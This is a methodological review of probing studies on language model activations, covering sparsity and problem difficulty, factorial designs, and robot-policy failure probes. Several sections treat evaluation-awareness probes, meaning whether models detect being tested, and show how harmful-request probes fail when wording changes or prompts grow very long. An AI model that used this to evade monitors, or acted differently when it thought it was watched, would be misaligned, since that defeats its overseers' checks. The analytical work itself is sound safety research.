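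In the knowledge-conflict experiment, the model received either a true statement or a corrupted one, such as a definition of an equation in which "9" replaced the word "two". Corrupted statements raised Top-5% Energy by 1.1 percentage points and Top-10% Energy by 1.0. Both increases were small, but chance can't explain them (p < 2 × 10⁻²⁹).

The long-context test uses LongReason, a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and varies the amount of background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Longer contexts made states in the final layers sparser but hardly changed those in the middle layers.

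A test in the appendix used very short contexts, giving Qwen2.5-1.5B one of four openings before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh. Top-5% Energy averaged 57.2 percent after a true sentence about bananas, 58.2 percent after an irrelevant true sentence, 59.8 percent after a false sentence about bananas, and 76.0 percent after a single random word. Here the shortest prompt produced by far the sparsest state. The measures disagree on one comparison, with the irrelevant sentence giving a sparser state than the true banana sentence by Top-5% Energy but a slightly denser one by the ℓ1 norm.

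### The synthetic knowledge graph

Real training text is too large and varied for anyone to say precisely what it contains. Jin and colleagues therefore trained small language models from scratch on facts from an artificial world of entities, relations and rules. One rule might be that if relation 1 links x to y and relation 2 links y to z, then relation 3 links x to z. Each fact is a short string made up of an entity, a relation and a second entity, and the model has to predict the second entity.

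They tested the models on facts from the training set (memorised), on unseen facts that follow from the rules (which they call in-distribution), and on a harder set of unseen facts (out-of-distribution). The table gives Top-5% Energy for the largest model (1.34 billion parameters), with accuracy in brackets.

| Training steps | Memorised | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
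| 1,500 | 30.28% (78%) | 30.54% (57%) | 30.84% (37%) |
| 2,000 | 30.00% (83%) | 30.23% (63%) | 30.55% (34%) |
| 2,500 | 29.60% (81%) | 29.75% (63%) | 30.11% (38%) |

In every row, less accurate sets are sparser, but the differences are tiny. At 2,500 steps, accuracy falls by 43 points between the memorised and out-of-distribution facts, while Top-5% Energy rises by half a point. All the Top-5% Energy values are close to the 28 percent expected from random normal numbers.

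According to the appendix, the set labeled in-distribution in the table consists of unseen facts whose shortest supporting rule has at least three steps. The out-of-distribution facts are also unseen, but they can be derived in one or two steps. They are harder because short rules are easy to satisfy, so several answers often fit the same query. Going from the in-distribution set to the out-of-distribution set therefore makes the task more ambiguous and reduces the number of steps. It doesn't obviously make the facts less familiar, because neither set was in the training data.

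This matters because the second step, between the two unseen sets, is the more dependable one. Jin and colleagues also report four results from smaller models. In all four, the out-of-distribution facts were the sparsest, but the memorised facts were at least as sparse as the in-distribution ones, even though accuracy was 21 to 29 points higher on the memorised facts. Sparsity therefore increased when the facts became more ambiguous, but not when they went from seen to unseen. Jin and colleagues attribute the missing trend to limited capacity and training, which is possible, but the results are at least as easy to explain by ambiguity as by unfamiliarity.

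On their account, a model in training develops dense states for patterns it has mastered and falls back on sparse ones elsewhere. The largest model's figures fit this poorly, because its states became denser at about the same rate on memorised facts and on out-of-distribution facts, which it never trained on and got no better at. Between 1,500 and 2,500 steps, Top-5% Energy fell by 0.68 points on the memorised facts and by 0.73 on the out-of-distribution facts.

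This account includes a mathematical argument meant to explain why the ℓ1 norm first fell during training and then rose. In the argument, the early fall comes from weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights, but according to the appendix, the models were trained without it. Even with weight decay, the shrinkage in the argument scales all coordinates equally, which lowers the ℓ1 norm but leaves Top-k Energy unchanged. The argument also concerns the average over a training set, so it doesn't imply that hard inputs will be sparser than easy ones.

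### What changed in each test

Jin and colleagues base their case mainly on agreement between results. Harder problems, extra options, false statements and longer contexts all produce sparser states in several model families, and a similar pattern appears in models trained only to predict the next token. The next table lists what else changed in each comparison. Its entries for familiarity are judgements, except for the knowledge graph.

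| Test | Difficulty | Length | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 1 to 5 | Higher | Possibly longer | Probably lower |
| 10 to 20 answer options | Higher | Longer | Probably lower |
| True to false statement | Probably higher | Nearly the same | Lower |
| 8K to 64K tokens | Higher | Longer | Probably lower |
| Sentence to single random word | Unclear | Shorter | Lower |
| Graph: memorised to unseen, long rules | Higher | Nearly the same | Lower |
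| Graph: unseen, long to short rules | Higher for the model, but fewer steps | Nearly the same | Both unseen |

The agreement does count against some explanations. Length alone can't be the cause, because false statements and the single random word produced sparser states without longer prompts. But difficulty and familiarity change together in most of the rows, and those tests would agree whether the only cause was difficulty or familiarity. More tests of the same kind would make the pattern more reliable but wouldn't clarify its cause.

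Sparsity may depend on what the model is about to write, or on how many continuations are plausible, neither of which is in the table. The model's output layer computes the next token from the last hidden state, and the long-context test found differences only in the final layers. Twenty options allow more answers than ten, and the hard facts in the graph often have several answers that fit.

The knowledge-conflict test has a more specific problem of this kind. Under the prompt in the appendix, the model must judge whether the statement is correct and answer "True" or "False". If the test used that prompt, the right answer was "True" for every intact statement and "False" for every corrupted one, so the gap could be a difference between states that precede two different words.

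Jin and colleagues describe the answer-option test as free of confounding changes in the text because the question stays the same, but adding options makes the prompt longer, and the new options resemble the old ones. In the published example, the added options also reuse the letters H, I and J and skip L. This may be an error in the paper, but if the actual prompts had the same labels, their format was unusual too. A simple check would be to add ten obviously absurd options of the same length, which would lengthen the prompt without making the question much harder.

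Sparsity can still be useful. Jin and colleagues used it to choose worked examples for a prompt, and Qwen2.5-7B then solved 76.6 percent of MATH-500, compared with 75.2 percent for an existing method. The difference is seven problems, which is weak evidence of a benefit, but the method doesn't require knowing why the states are sparse.

### Averages and single problems

The correlation of −0.915 on MATH-500 comes from five points, one for each level. With so few points, a standard 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.99 to −0.17. The larger problem is that averaging removes most of the variation between problems. If sparsity has a correlation of r with the level over single problems, and each level has n problems, the correlation over the level averages will be about

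r / √(r² + (1 − r²) / n).

MATH-500 has an average of 100 problems per level. If level and sparsity had a correlation of 0.2 across single problems, the correlation across the level averages would be about 0.90 (0.2 / √(0.04 + 0.0096)). The published figure uses accuracy instead of level, but accuracy falls as the level rises, so the same reasoning applies. With a correlation of 0.2, a random level-5 problem would produce a sparser state than a random level-1 problem about 66 percent of the time. For neighbouring levels, the harder problem would produce the sparser state 54 percent of the time.

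The revision also reports correlations of about this size over single problems. For Top-5% Energy they are 0.13 and 0.27, and at layer 8 the relationship reverses. Difficulty therefore accounts for about 2 and 7 percent of the variation in sparsity. Jin and colleagues note that changes in the ℓ1 norm can be weak or noisy for individual inputs. This doesn't undermine a claim about averages, but it does mean that sparsity is a poor measure of how hard a particular problem is, and that much of the variation in sparsity could come from other covariates.

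### How activations encode difficulty

Probes recover difficulty much better than sparsity does. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes had rank correlations above 0.8 with students' results on individual problems. They also found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it solved them reliably. Comparisons of activations from later in a model's answer therefore confound difficulty with reasoning length.

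*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) examines what such a probe detects. The probe could read difficulty from every layer, but it needed many directions in the activations to do so. Its readings were nearly the same across four models (rank correlations of at least 0.926), and surface features of the problems explained about half the variance in them. In the sparsity results, by contrast, long contexts affected only the final layers. The two papers studied different models, but together they suggest that sparsity is at most a side effect of difficulty in late layers, not how the network stores difficulty.

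The same paper also tested whether the model uses the direction the probe found. Shifting Qwen's activations along it by two standard deviations at layer 15 changed the probe's readings in later layers but not the length of Qwen's reasoning.

A probe's success at predicting a model's errors can depend heavily on the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) call this the question-side effect in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They point out that a model strong in science and weak in history will make more errors on history questions, so a probe that only recognises the subject can predict errors without detecting what the model knows. Yes-or-no questions offer another shortcut, because guessing gets half of them right. They propose subtracting the accuracy achievable with question information alone from the probe's accuracy. This assumes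 that question information and the model's knowledge contribute separately, which is a rough approximation because a question's subject and the model's knowledge of it are related.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) carried out one of the more careful re-tests in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict whether a mathematics answer would be correct. The probe's AUC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was more than chance would explain, but less than the 0.05 they had required in advance.

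They then asked which wrong answers the probe misses. In some failures, which they call near misses, a fresh continuation could still have reached the right answer from every point they checked. In others, a particular step made recovery very unlikely. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe predicted success for 47 percent of near misses and 81 percent of failures with such a step, a difference of 34 percentage points. Controlling for problem difficulty, length of the reasoning, position of the answer, and the best success rate available from the start reduced the difference by nearly two thirds, to 12.5 points (95 percent interval 10.4 to 14.3). For the smaller model, the difference with these controls was 3.7 points.

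A third group of failures contains problems that were beyond the model's ability from the start. By definition, the model's best success rate on these problems never overlaps with its best rate on the other groups, and Subhnil and colleagues rightly compared them without controls instead of extrapolating.

A control can also matter in one sample and not in another, so a single sample can give a misleadingly firm answer. Kirin measured how much hidden states improve the prediction of correctness just before the final answer, then added the number of proof steps and the prompt length to the baseline. On 680 logic questions, the improvement in AUC hardly changed, from 0.111 to 0.106. On 599 new questions from the same generator, it fell from 0.095 to 0.032, with an interval that included zero.

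### A comparison that would separate the explanations

To distinguish familiarity from difficulty, a researcher needs familiar and unfamiliar problems that match on number of solution steps, length and human solve rate. Kazei's benchmark partly meets this need by including obscure questions from before the training cutoff, about facts that are probably in the training data but that the model still gets wrong. A probe that predicts correctness among the pre-cutoff questions can't be relying on the cutoff. But obscure facts are presumably rarer in the training data than famous ones, so the benchmark controls for date better than for familiarity.

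A better comparison is easiest to make with the knowledge graph, because the researcher chooses the training data. The researcher could group all the facts that follow from the rules by the number of steps and the number of answers that fit, then put a random half of each group in the training data. After training, a difference in Top-k Energy between the halves would be an effect of familiarity, including any effect of training making those facts easier for the model. Comparing unseen facts that have one fitting answer with unseen facts that have several, at the same number of steps, would measure the effect of ambiguity.

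For a full-sized model, recurring mathematics contests are a good source of problems, since they publish new ones every year and student results are available for many of them. The researcher would pair each problem from after the training cutoff with an older one that has a similar solve rate, number of steps and number of tokens, and the same answer format. If unfamiliarity makes states sparser, the new problems should produce sparser states than their older partners. If difficulty does, the states should be about equally sparse within each pair, and hard old problems should produce sparser states than easy old ones. Both effects may be real, and the design can estimate each.

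If the correlation over single problems is 0.2, the study would need about 750 problems in each set to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as one MATH-500 level. One year of a contest supplies far fewer, so researchers would need to pool several contests or settle for detecting larger differences. They would also need to check that the students taking the contests were comparable from year to year, because otherwise equal solve rates would not mean equal difficulty.

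## Experiments that vary one property at a time

Researchers can pair new contest problems with old ones only if suitable partners exist, but they can create partners by writing or editing the inputs themselves. In a paired design, they make two versions of each input that differ in a single property. In a factorial design, they build inputs for every combination of two or more properties, so that no property predicts another.

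### Crossing purpose with format

Probes for evaluation awareness may detect only prompt format, because benchmark questions have a fixed layout, often with lettered options, and chat messages don't. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, published in March 2026, Devbunova separated purpose (evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use) from format (benchmark or casual) by using prompts with every combination of the two.

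| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | First user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

For the rewritten cell, Devbunova had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, turn ShareGPT messages into multiple-choice questions or word problems, leaving out messages that suited neither form. Length was also a confounder, since the median length was 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for raw user messages. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of user messages from each bin, which gave 1,076 inputs per set.

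The standard probe was trained only on the benchmark questions and the length-matched user messages, as in earlier studies. A decorrelated probe was trained on all four cells, where format no longer predicts purpose. Both probes used activations at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of inputs that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten messages |
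|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Decorrelated | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

With all four cells, it is possible to calculate the effect of each property while holding the other fixed. For the standard probe,

effect of format = ½ × [(98.8 − 0.0) + (94.5 − 0.0)] ≈ 97 points

effect of purpose = ½ × [(98.8 − 94.5) + (0.0 − 0.0)] ≈ 2 points.

A study with only the two usual cells would have found a difference of 98.8 points but could not have divided it between purpose and format. For the decorrelated probe, the same calculation gives about 96 points for purpose and 3 for format.

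The standard probe gave almost the same results at every layer Devbunova reports, from 8 to 31. It was also insensitive to tone. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user messages in academic prose without changing their layout, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation.

Rewriting a text to change one property can easily change another. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers in some of the multiple-choice rewrites. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe labelled only 55 to 70 percent of the rewrites as evaluation. The answers had hidden part of the effect of format, but an unintended change could as easily have exaggerated it.

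There is strong evidence that the standard probe detects format, at least for this one model, but it is less clear that the decorrelated probe detects purpose. The purpose labels describe where a text came from, which may not be apparent from the text itself. The first line of a MuTual dialogue, for example, reads like any other line of dialogue. A user's message rewritten as a four-option question looks like an exam question, so a model that treated it as a test would not obviously be wrong.

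Devbunova also tested the decorrelated probe on held-out inputs from the four cells it was trained on. A probe can do well on this test by recognising which of the four collections an input came from. A plane can always separate four points two against two if they don't all lie in one plane, so if the four collections have clearly distinct activations, a linear probe can probably learn any way of pairing them. One pairing is by purpose and another is by format. The third groups the benchmark questions with the ShareGPT messages, and the MuTual lines with the rewritten messages, which corresponds to no concept of interest. If a probe trained on this third pairing were just as accurate, the 7.2 percent would be no evidence that the model represents purpose. A better test would use new sources for each cell, such as a benchmark and a set of user messages the probe had never seen.

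Length could also have helped the decorrelated probe to recognise the collections. Only the benchmark questions and the ShareGPT messages are matched for length. The rewritten messages are slightly longer, and the MuTual lines are shorter.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on the same dataset, but measured the models' own classifications rather than their activations. The best model reached an AUC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, no better than guessing, compared with 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. It recognised over 90 percent of the genuine benchmark questions as evaluation but almost none of the rewritten messages as deployment. We would expect this result if the model relied on layout, but also if the texts didn't reveal their purpose. Human raters could help decide between these explanations, because a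 low human score would support the second.

### Many wordings of one contrast

Researchers who cross two properties must still choose how to word each condition, and even a neutral change of wording can affect the results. When Nayan and colleagues paraphrased the questions in another test of evaluation awareness, accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 36 models and improved in some others.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures how much a probe's results depend on how its prompts are framed. Noël wrote six evaluation framings, which tell a model that it is being evaluated, and six deployment framings, which tell it that it is in ordinary use. Crossing them gives 36 pairs, all with the same task text. For each pair, Noël subtracted the average activation under the deployment framing from the average under the evaluation framing. The resulting direction in activation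 space works as a simple probe.

Noël then tested each direction on 400 separate prompts from a published dataset, each labelled as testing or deployment. A model's score is the AUC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Researchers have used scores of this kind to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Noël's main analysis covers four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows three of the 36 pairs. They share the same evaluation framing, which describes a supervised trial with human observers, and differ only in the deployment framing.

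| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Over all 36 pairs, the correlation between model size and the score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative values. Chaudhary and colleagues had earlier reported that the score rises with model size, and Manek had reported the opposite. Both of their correlations fall within the range that Noël produced by changing only the framing.

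This doesn't refute either study, because their trends cover 15 and 11 models and Noël did not rerun either full set with new framings. Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation also survived the one correction Noël could apply, for choosing the best of many layers, falling only from 0.600 to 0.561. But it's impossible to tell from a single pair of framings whether a trend comes from the models or from the wording.

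A correlation over four models is usually too noisy to interpret. To check whether the trends were reproducible, Noël split the 400 test prompts into random halves and computed each pair's trend on each half. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, which corresponds to about 0.87 for the full set of prompts, so each pair of framings has a fairly stable trend on these four models. Two other model families also had both positive and negative correlations, though most were positive (67 percent in Qwen3 and 83 percent in OLMo-2).

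Noël also calculated how reliably such scores rank models. If a study averages over k pairs of framings and n sets of test prompts, then

reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw / k + σ²ₘᵢ / n + σ²ᵣ / (k × n)).

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models that holds across framings and prompts. The term σ²ₘw measures how far different framings favour different models, σ²ₘᵢ measures how far different test prompts do, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. In the Qwen2.5 data, σ²ₘw was 13.4 times σ²ₘᵢ. The reliability of the usual design, with one pair of framings, was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. The exact values depend heavily on the four models, and reliability was as high as 0.263 in the other families. Regardless, a researcher with time for more data should write more framings before collecting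 more test prompts.

The directions show the same dependence. Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction), while two built from different framings had an average similarity of only 0.37. The task text is identical in both conditions, so subtracting the averages cancels it and leaves the effect of the framing, including its incidental words. In Noël's breakdown, 27 percent of the variation in directions was common to all the framings, 40 percent was specific to the evaluation framing and 32 percent to the deployment framing. If any part of these directions represents evaluation in general, it must lie in the common 27 percent, though that could also reflect words or themes that all the framings share.

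Seemingly trivial choices in the code also affected the results. During the project, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results. Twelve versions of the method all fit the published description, yet the choice of version accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance in scores.

The 400 test prompts are also confounded, because the "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. Almost any direction therefore separates them to some extent. To measure this, Noël took the prompt pairs from Manek's study and randomly swapped which prompt in each pair was labeled as evaluation. The resulting directions carry no consistent information about evaluation, but their scores were 70 to 116 percent of the published directions' scores.

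Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used one set of 16 matched pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair suggests ordinary use, for example by telling the model it is talking to a real user, and the other suggests a test. They built a direction from the pairs in each of six models and tested it on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. The AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in every model.

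They acknowledge that the test prompts differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect surface features because the 16 pairs hold style and content fixed. Matching the pairs used to build the direction doesn't remove the differences between the test prompts, though. For instance, the words that mark a prompt as an evaluation may also make it slightly more formal, and MASK prompts may be more formal than WildChat messages, so the direction could separate the two by formality. Noël's results add the concern that 16 pairs with similar framings cover 16 tasks but hardly more than one wording.

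As a check, Heidari and colleagues tried random directions and report AUCs close to 0.5, with little spread. The average would be near 0.5 however different the two sets of prompts were, because a random direction and its opposite have AUCs that add up to 1. The small spread, however, makes it unlikely that an arbitrary direction would have separated the two sets of prompts. It does not rule out a direction for formality.

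Heidari and colleagues report a result in their appendix that counts against a general representation of evaluation. In the middle layers of Nemotron3-49B, with activations averaged over all tokens, the direction separated MASK from WildChat with an AUC of about 0.3, so it tended to rank them in the wrong order. A threshold and orientation chosen on GSM8K and TruthfulQA also failed on MASK. They conclude that the sign of the separation depends on the benchmark in this model. A direction that represented being tested should have the same sign on all three benchmarks.

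### When a probe fails on new data

Many researchers train a probe on one dataset and test it on another, instead of designing a contrast that varies one property. The probe can fail on the second dataset even if the representation of the property hasn't changed, but researchers often take a fall in accuracy as a sign that the network represents the shifted inputs differently.

Suppose one coordinate h of the activation is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. Another coordinate c is +1 for the phrasing typical of the harmful training examples and −1 for any other phrasing. A probe for harmful requests computes h + 2c and flags positive scores. In the training data, h and c always agree, so the scores are +3 and −3 and the probe makes no mistakes. A harmless request in the typical phrasing scores −1 + 2 = +1, so the probe wrongly flags it, although the network represents harm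 exactly as before.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation for probes that detect harmful requests. The researchers trained probes on the last layer's activation at the last token in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98 percent when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests. They then trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three other datasets.

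The reported fall in accuracy was 15 to 99 percentage points, but it varied greatly by test set. Accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests, and by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a set of harmless ones. Each set contains a single class, so a probe that called everything harmless would score 0 percent on HarmBench and 100 percent on Dolly. Part of the fall could therefore come from a misplaced threshold, with the probe still scoring harmful requests higher than harmless ones.

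This is probably not the whole explanation. For Gemma-3-27b, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged about 10 percent of the harmless Dolly requests and none of the harmful HarmBench ones. On six of the seven models, probes trained on this dataset flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. A likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mainly of instructions, as do HarmBench and AdvBench. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would make the same errors. The probes trained on BeaverTailsEval did somewhat better, and four of the seven flagged a clearly larger share of HarmBench than of Dolly.

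Wang and colleagues then built controlled datasets to test whether the probes depended on wording. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the request's grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. For another version, GPT-4o rephrased these harmless requests. The table shows how often probes trained with Alpaca classified each version correctly.

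| Model | Test set | Harmful, original phrasing | Harmless, original phrasing | Harmless, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

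The middle column means that the probes flagged 64 to 79 percent of requests about harmless things because of how they were phrased. Content also had some influence, since the probes flagged about 99 percent of the harmful originals. The replacement words may also have given the probes other clues. GPT-4o was told to choose harmless words that looked or sounded like the harmful ones, which can produce odd sentences. Rephrasing would have removed that oddness along with the original structure.

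The comparison varies both content (harmful or harmless) and phrasing (original or new), but it doesn't include harmful requests in the new phrasing. Without them, the table can't show whether the probes responded to the harmless content of the rephrased requests or would have classified anything rephrased by GPT-4o as harmless.

These results support the explanation that the probes had learned wording. So does another test, in which Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each request was harmful. The models were right on at least 96.5 percent of requests in every dataset tested, including those on which the probes had failed, so they can recognise harm in these requests. But asking changes the prompt, and a model might work out whether a request is harmful only when asked, so the test doesn't establish that the activations the probes used contained this information.

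Training a new probe on the shifted inputs is a more direct test. If it succeeds, the network's activations on those inputs contain the information. If a single probe succeeds on both the in-distribution and shifted inputs, the network also encodes the information in an at least partly similar way on both.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports such a comparison for prompt length. The paper describes probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 13.7 percent of these requests in short prompts and 99.1 percent in very long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10.0 and 87.9 percent. But an attention probe whose training included long prompts missed only 9.4 percent in short prompts and 1.3 percent in long ones, so the activations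 for long prompts did contain the information needed to detect the requests.

The simple probe's failure has a plausible arithmetic cause. It averages a score over all n tokens in the prompt:

probe score = (1/n) × Σ w · xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the activation at token j and w is the probe's weight vector. If the relevant request takes up 500 tokens of a 500,000-token prompt, it contributes only 0.1 percent of the average. The score would collapse even if the activations for those 500 tokens stayed exactly the same. In line with this, a probe that averages over short windows and takes the highest result missed only 3.0 percent of requests in long prompts, although Kramár and colleagues had trained it on short ones. A researcher who had tried only the simple probe might have concluded that the model loses track of harmful content in long prompts.

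The long prompts also contained a lot of code and made different requests, so length wasn't the only thing that changed. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) came closer to varying one property at a time. Each prompt lists pairs of words, such as names of things and the actions assigned to them, then adds distracting text and asks which action belongs to one of the things. Models often give the wrong action, and a probe can sometimes recover the right one from the activations.

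A probe might get the answer right by detecting which actions the prompt contains or which one came last. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list of eight pairs and its order fixed and asked about each thing in turn. A probe that used only the list and its order would be right on exactly one of the eight prompts, or 12.5 percent of the time. Actual accuracy averaged about 50 percent across 16 models, with a range of 11 to 98 percent. This result is unusually clean because only one word of the prompt changes and, under the rival explanations, accuracy would be an exact, known number.

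They also built an error detector that compares the probe's answer with the model's, and measured how far its AUC exceeded that of the model's own confidence. They trained the probes once, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference from that text. The table shows the average results over six models and the results for OLMoE-1B-7B, the model on which the detector's advantage was least stable.

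| Change from training | Mean advantage in AUC | Advantage for OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.018 |
| New vocabulary | 0.110 | 0.039 |
| New distracting text | 0.104 | 0.032 |
| New amount of interference | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| New vocabulary and text | 0.074 | −0.081 |
| New interference and text | 0.073 | −0.149 |

Testing one change at a time shows which change reduces the advantage most, and here it was the amount of interference. But such tests can miss interactions, which are effects that appear only when changes are combined. For OLMoE, new text and new interference each increased the advantage when they occurred alone, but together they turned it into a clear disadvantage. Every row of the table compares two detectors, so a stable advantage could mean that both became worse by the same amount.

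### Identical starts in a robot simulator

Paired designs are also difficult to use with robots and other agents, because their actions affect what they see next. OpenVLA is a seven-billion-parameter network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran it in a simulator on five tasks, with 20 episodes per task in each condition. They loaded the same stored starting states every time and changed only the image the network received. In the occlusion condition, a black rectangle covered part of the image.

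OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with the normal image and 17 of 100 with occlusion. Both conditions had the same instructions, object positions and simulated physics, so there is good evidence that the occlusion caused the drop, at least for these tasks and starting states.

Another result casts some doubt on how comparable the runs were. Mahato and Ren report no failures in 100 episodes with altered colours. Taken literally, this means that changing the colours raised the success rate from 57 to 100 percent. It is hard to see why the change would help so much. Some other setting may have differed between the runs, or the log may have missed failures. Mahato and Ren treat this condition only as one in which they could not test their probes.

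Identical starts guarantee identical states only at the first step. After that, each step depends on the one before:

actionₜ = policy(altered image of stateₜ)

stateₜ₊₁ = simulator(stateₜ, actionₜ).

At the first step, the arm and the objects are in the same place in both conditions, and the black rectangle is the only difference. If the rectangle changes the first action even slightly, the arm is in a different place at the second step, and the images then differ in both the rectangle and the arm's position. By step 100, the arm in the normal episode may be lifting an object that the arm in the occluded episode never reached. A difference between the network's activations at that step could come from the rectangle, the position of the arm or how much of the task is complete.

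These later differences are consequences of the occlusion, so they are mediators, not confounders. The average difference at step 100 is still a valid estimate of the total effect of occluding the camera from the start, provided the comparison includes every episode, even those that have already ended. But it does not measure how the network processes an occluded image of a given scene. To measure that, a researcher could record the states from a normal episode, render each one with and without the rectangle, and run the network on both images in each pair without carrying out its actions. The researcher could do the same with states from occluded episodes, which include situations that normal episodes rarely reach.

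Mahato and Ren's main measurement was a linear probe, trained on activations from each step of occluded episodes to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. At layer 16, it separated the last 15 or so steps before a failure from the other steps in failed occluded episodes with an AUC of 0.972. A measure of how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.496. Without further training, the probe had an AUC of 0.689 in failed episodes with camera jitter, where the image was displaced.

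The rectangle's presence cannot explain the 0.972, because every step in that comparison had one, but elapsed time might. The steps before a failure usually come late in an episode. If the robot fails by running out of time, they are the last steps, and elapsed time alone would rank them perfectly. The training data may have strengthened this link, because within failed episodes, the examples of steps not close to failure all came from more than 60 steps before it. However, every step of the successful episodes also counted as such an example. A signal of elapsed time or task progress could also carry over to camera jitter, where failures come late too. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that they can't rule out a signal for task progress or poor image quality.

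Mahato and Ren tested the probe on separate runs that had the same starting states and random seed as its training runs, which can recreate nearly the same episodes. The 0.972 is therefore weak evidence of how well the probe predicts new episodes. The jitter result has the same weakness, although jitter probably made the episodes less alike. Pairing is useful for comparing conditions, but a test of prediction needs starting states that were not in the probe's training runs.

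To test the clock explanation, the researcher could compare a step shortly before a failure with the same-numbered steps in successful episodes under the same occlusion, and check whether the probe still scores the failing episode higher. With only 17 successful occluded episodes, the comparison would be imprecise, and some late failures would have no match because the successful episodes had already ended. The researcher could run more episodes, or shrink the rectangle until success and failure were about equally common.

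## Tests of matching on measured difficulty

Researchers who can't build their own pairs of inputs have to match on some measure of difficulty, such as the share of people or models that get an item wrong. Any such measure is an estimate, so two sets matched on it can still differ in true difficulty. The best evidence comes from studies that rebuilt well-known test sets and compared models' accuracy on the old and new versions. These studies measured accuracy, not activations, but the statistical problem is the same because it arises when a researcher chooses the inputs, before any network processes them. If the chosen inputs differ in true difficulty, every measurement that depends on difficulty, such as accuracy or the sparsity of a layer, will differ too.

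### ImageNet-v2

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure to build a new test set and find out whether the classifiers had become fitted to those particular images. They collected photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, one of the original sources. They then asked paid online annotators to select, from grids of 48 images, every image that belonged to a named category.

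An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who select it. A low value suggests that the image is confusing or its label is wrong. At least ten annotators saw each image. The grids also contained some of the original test images, so the same annotators judged old and new images together.

Recht and colleagues assembled three new test sets of 10,000 images each. The original test images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

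| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution of selection frequencies as the original, by category | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest selection frequencies in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

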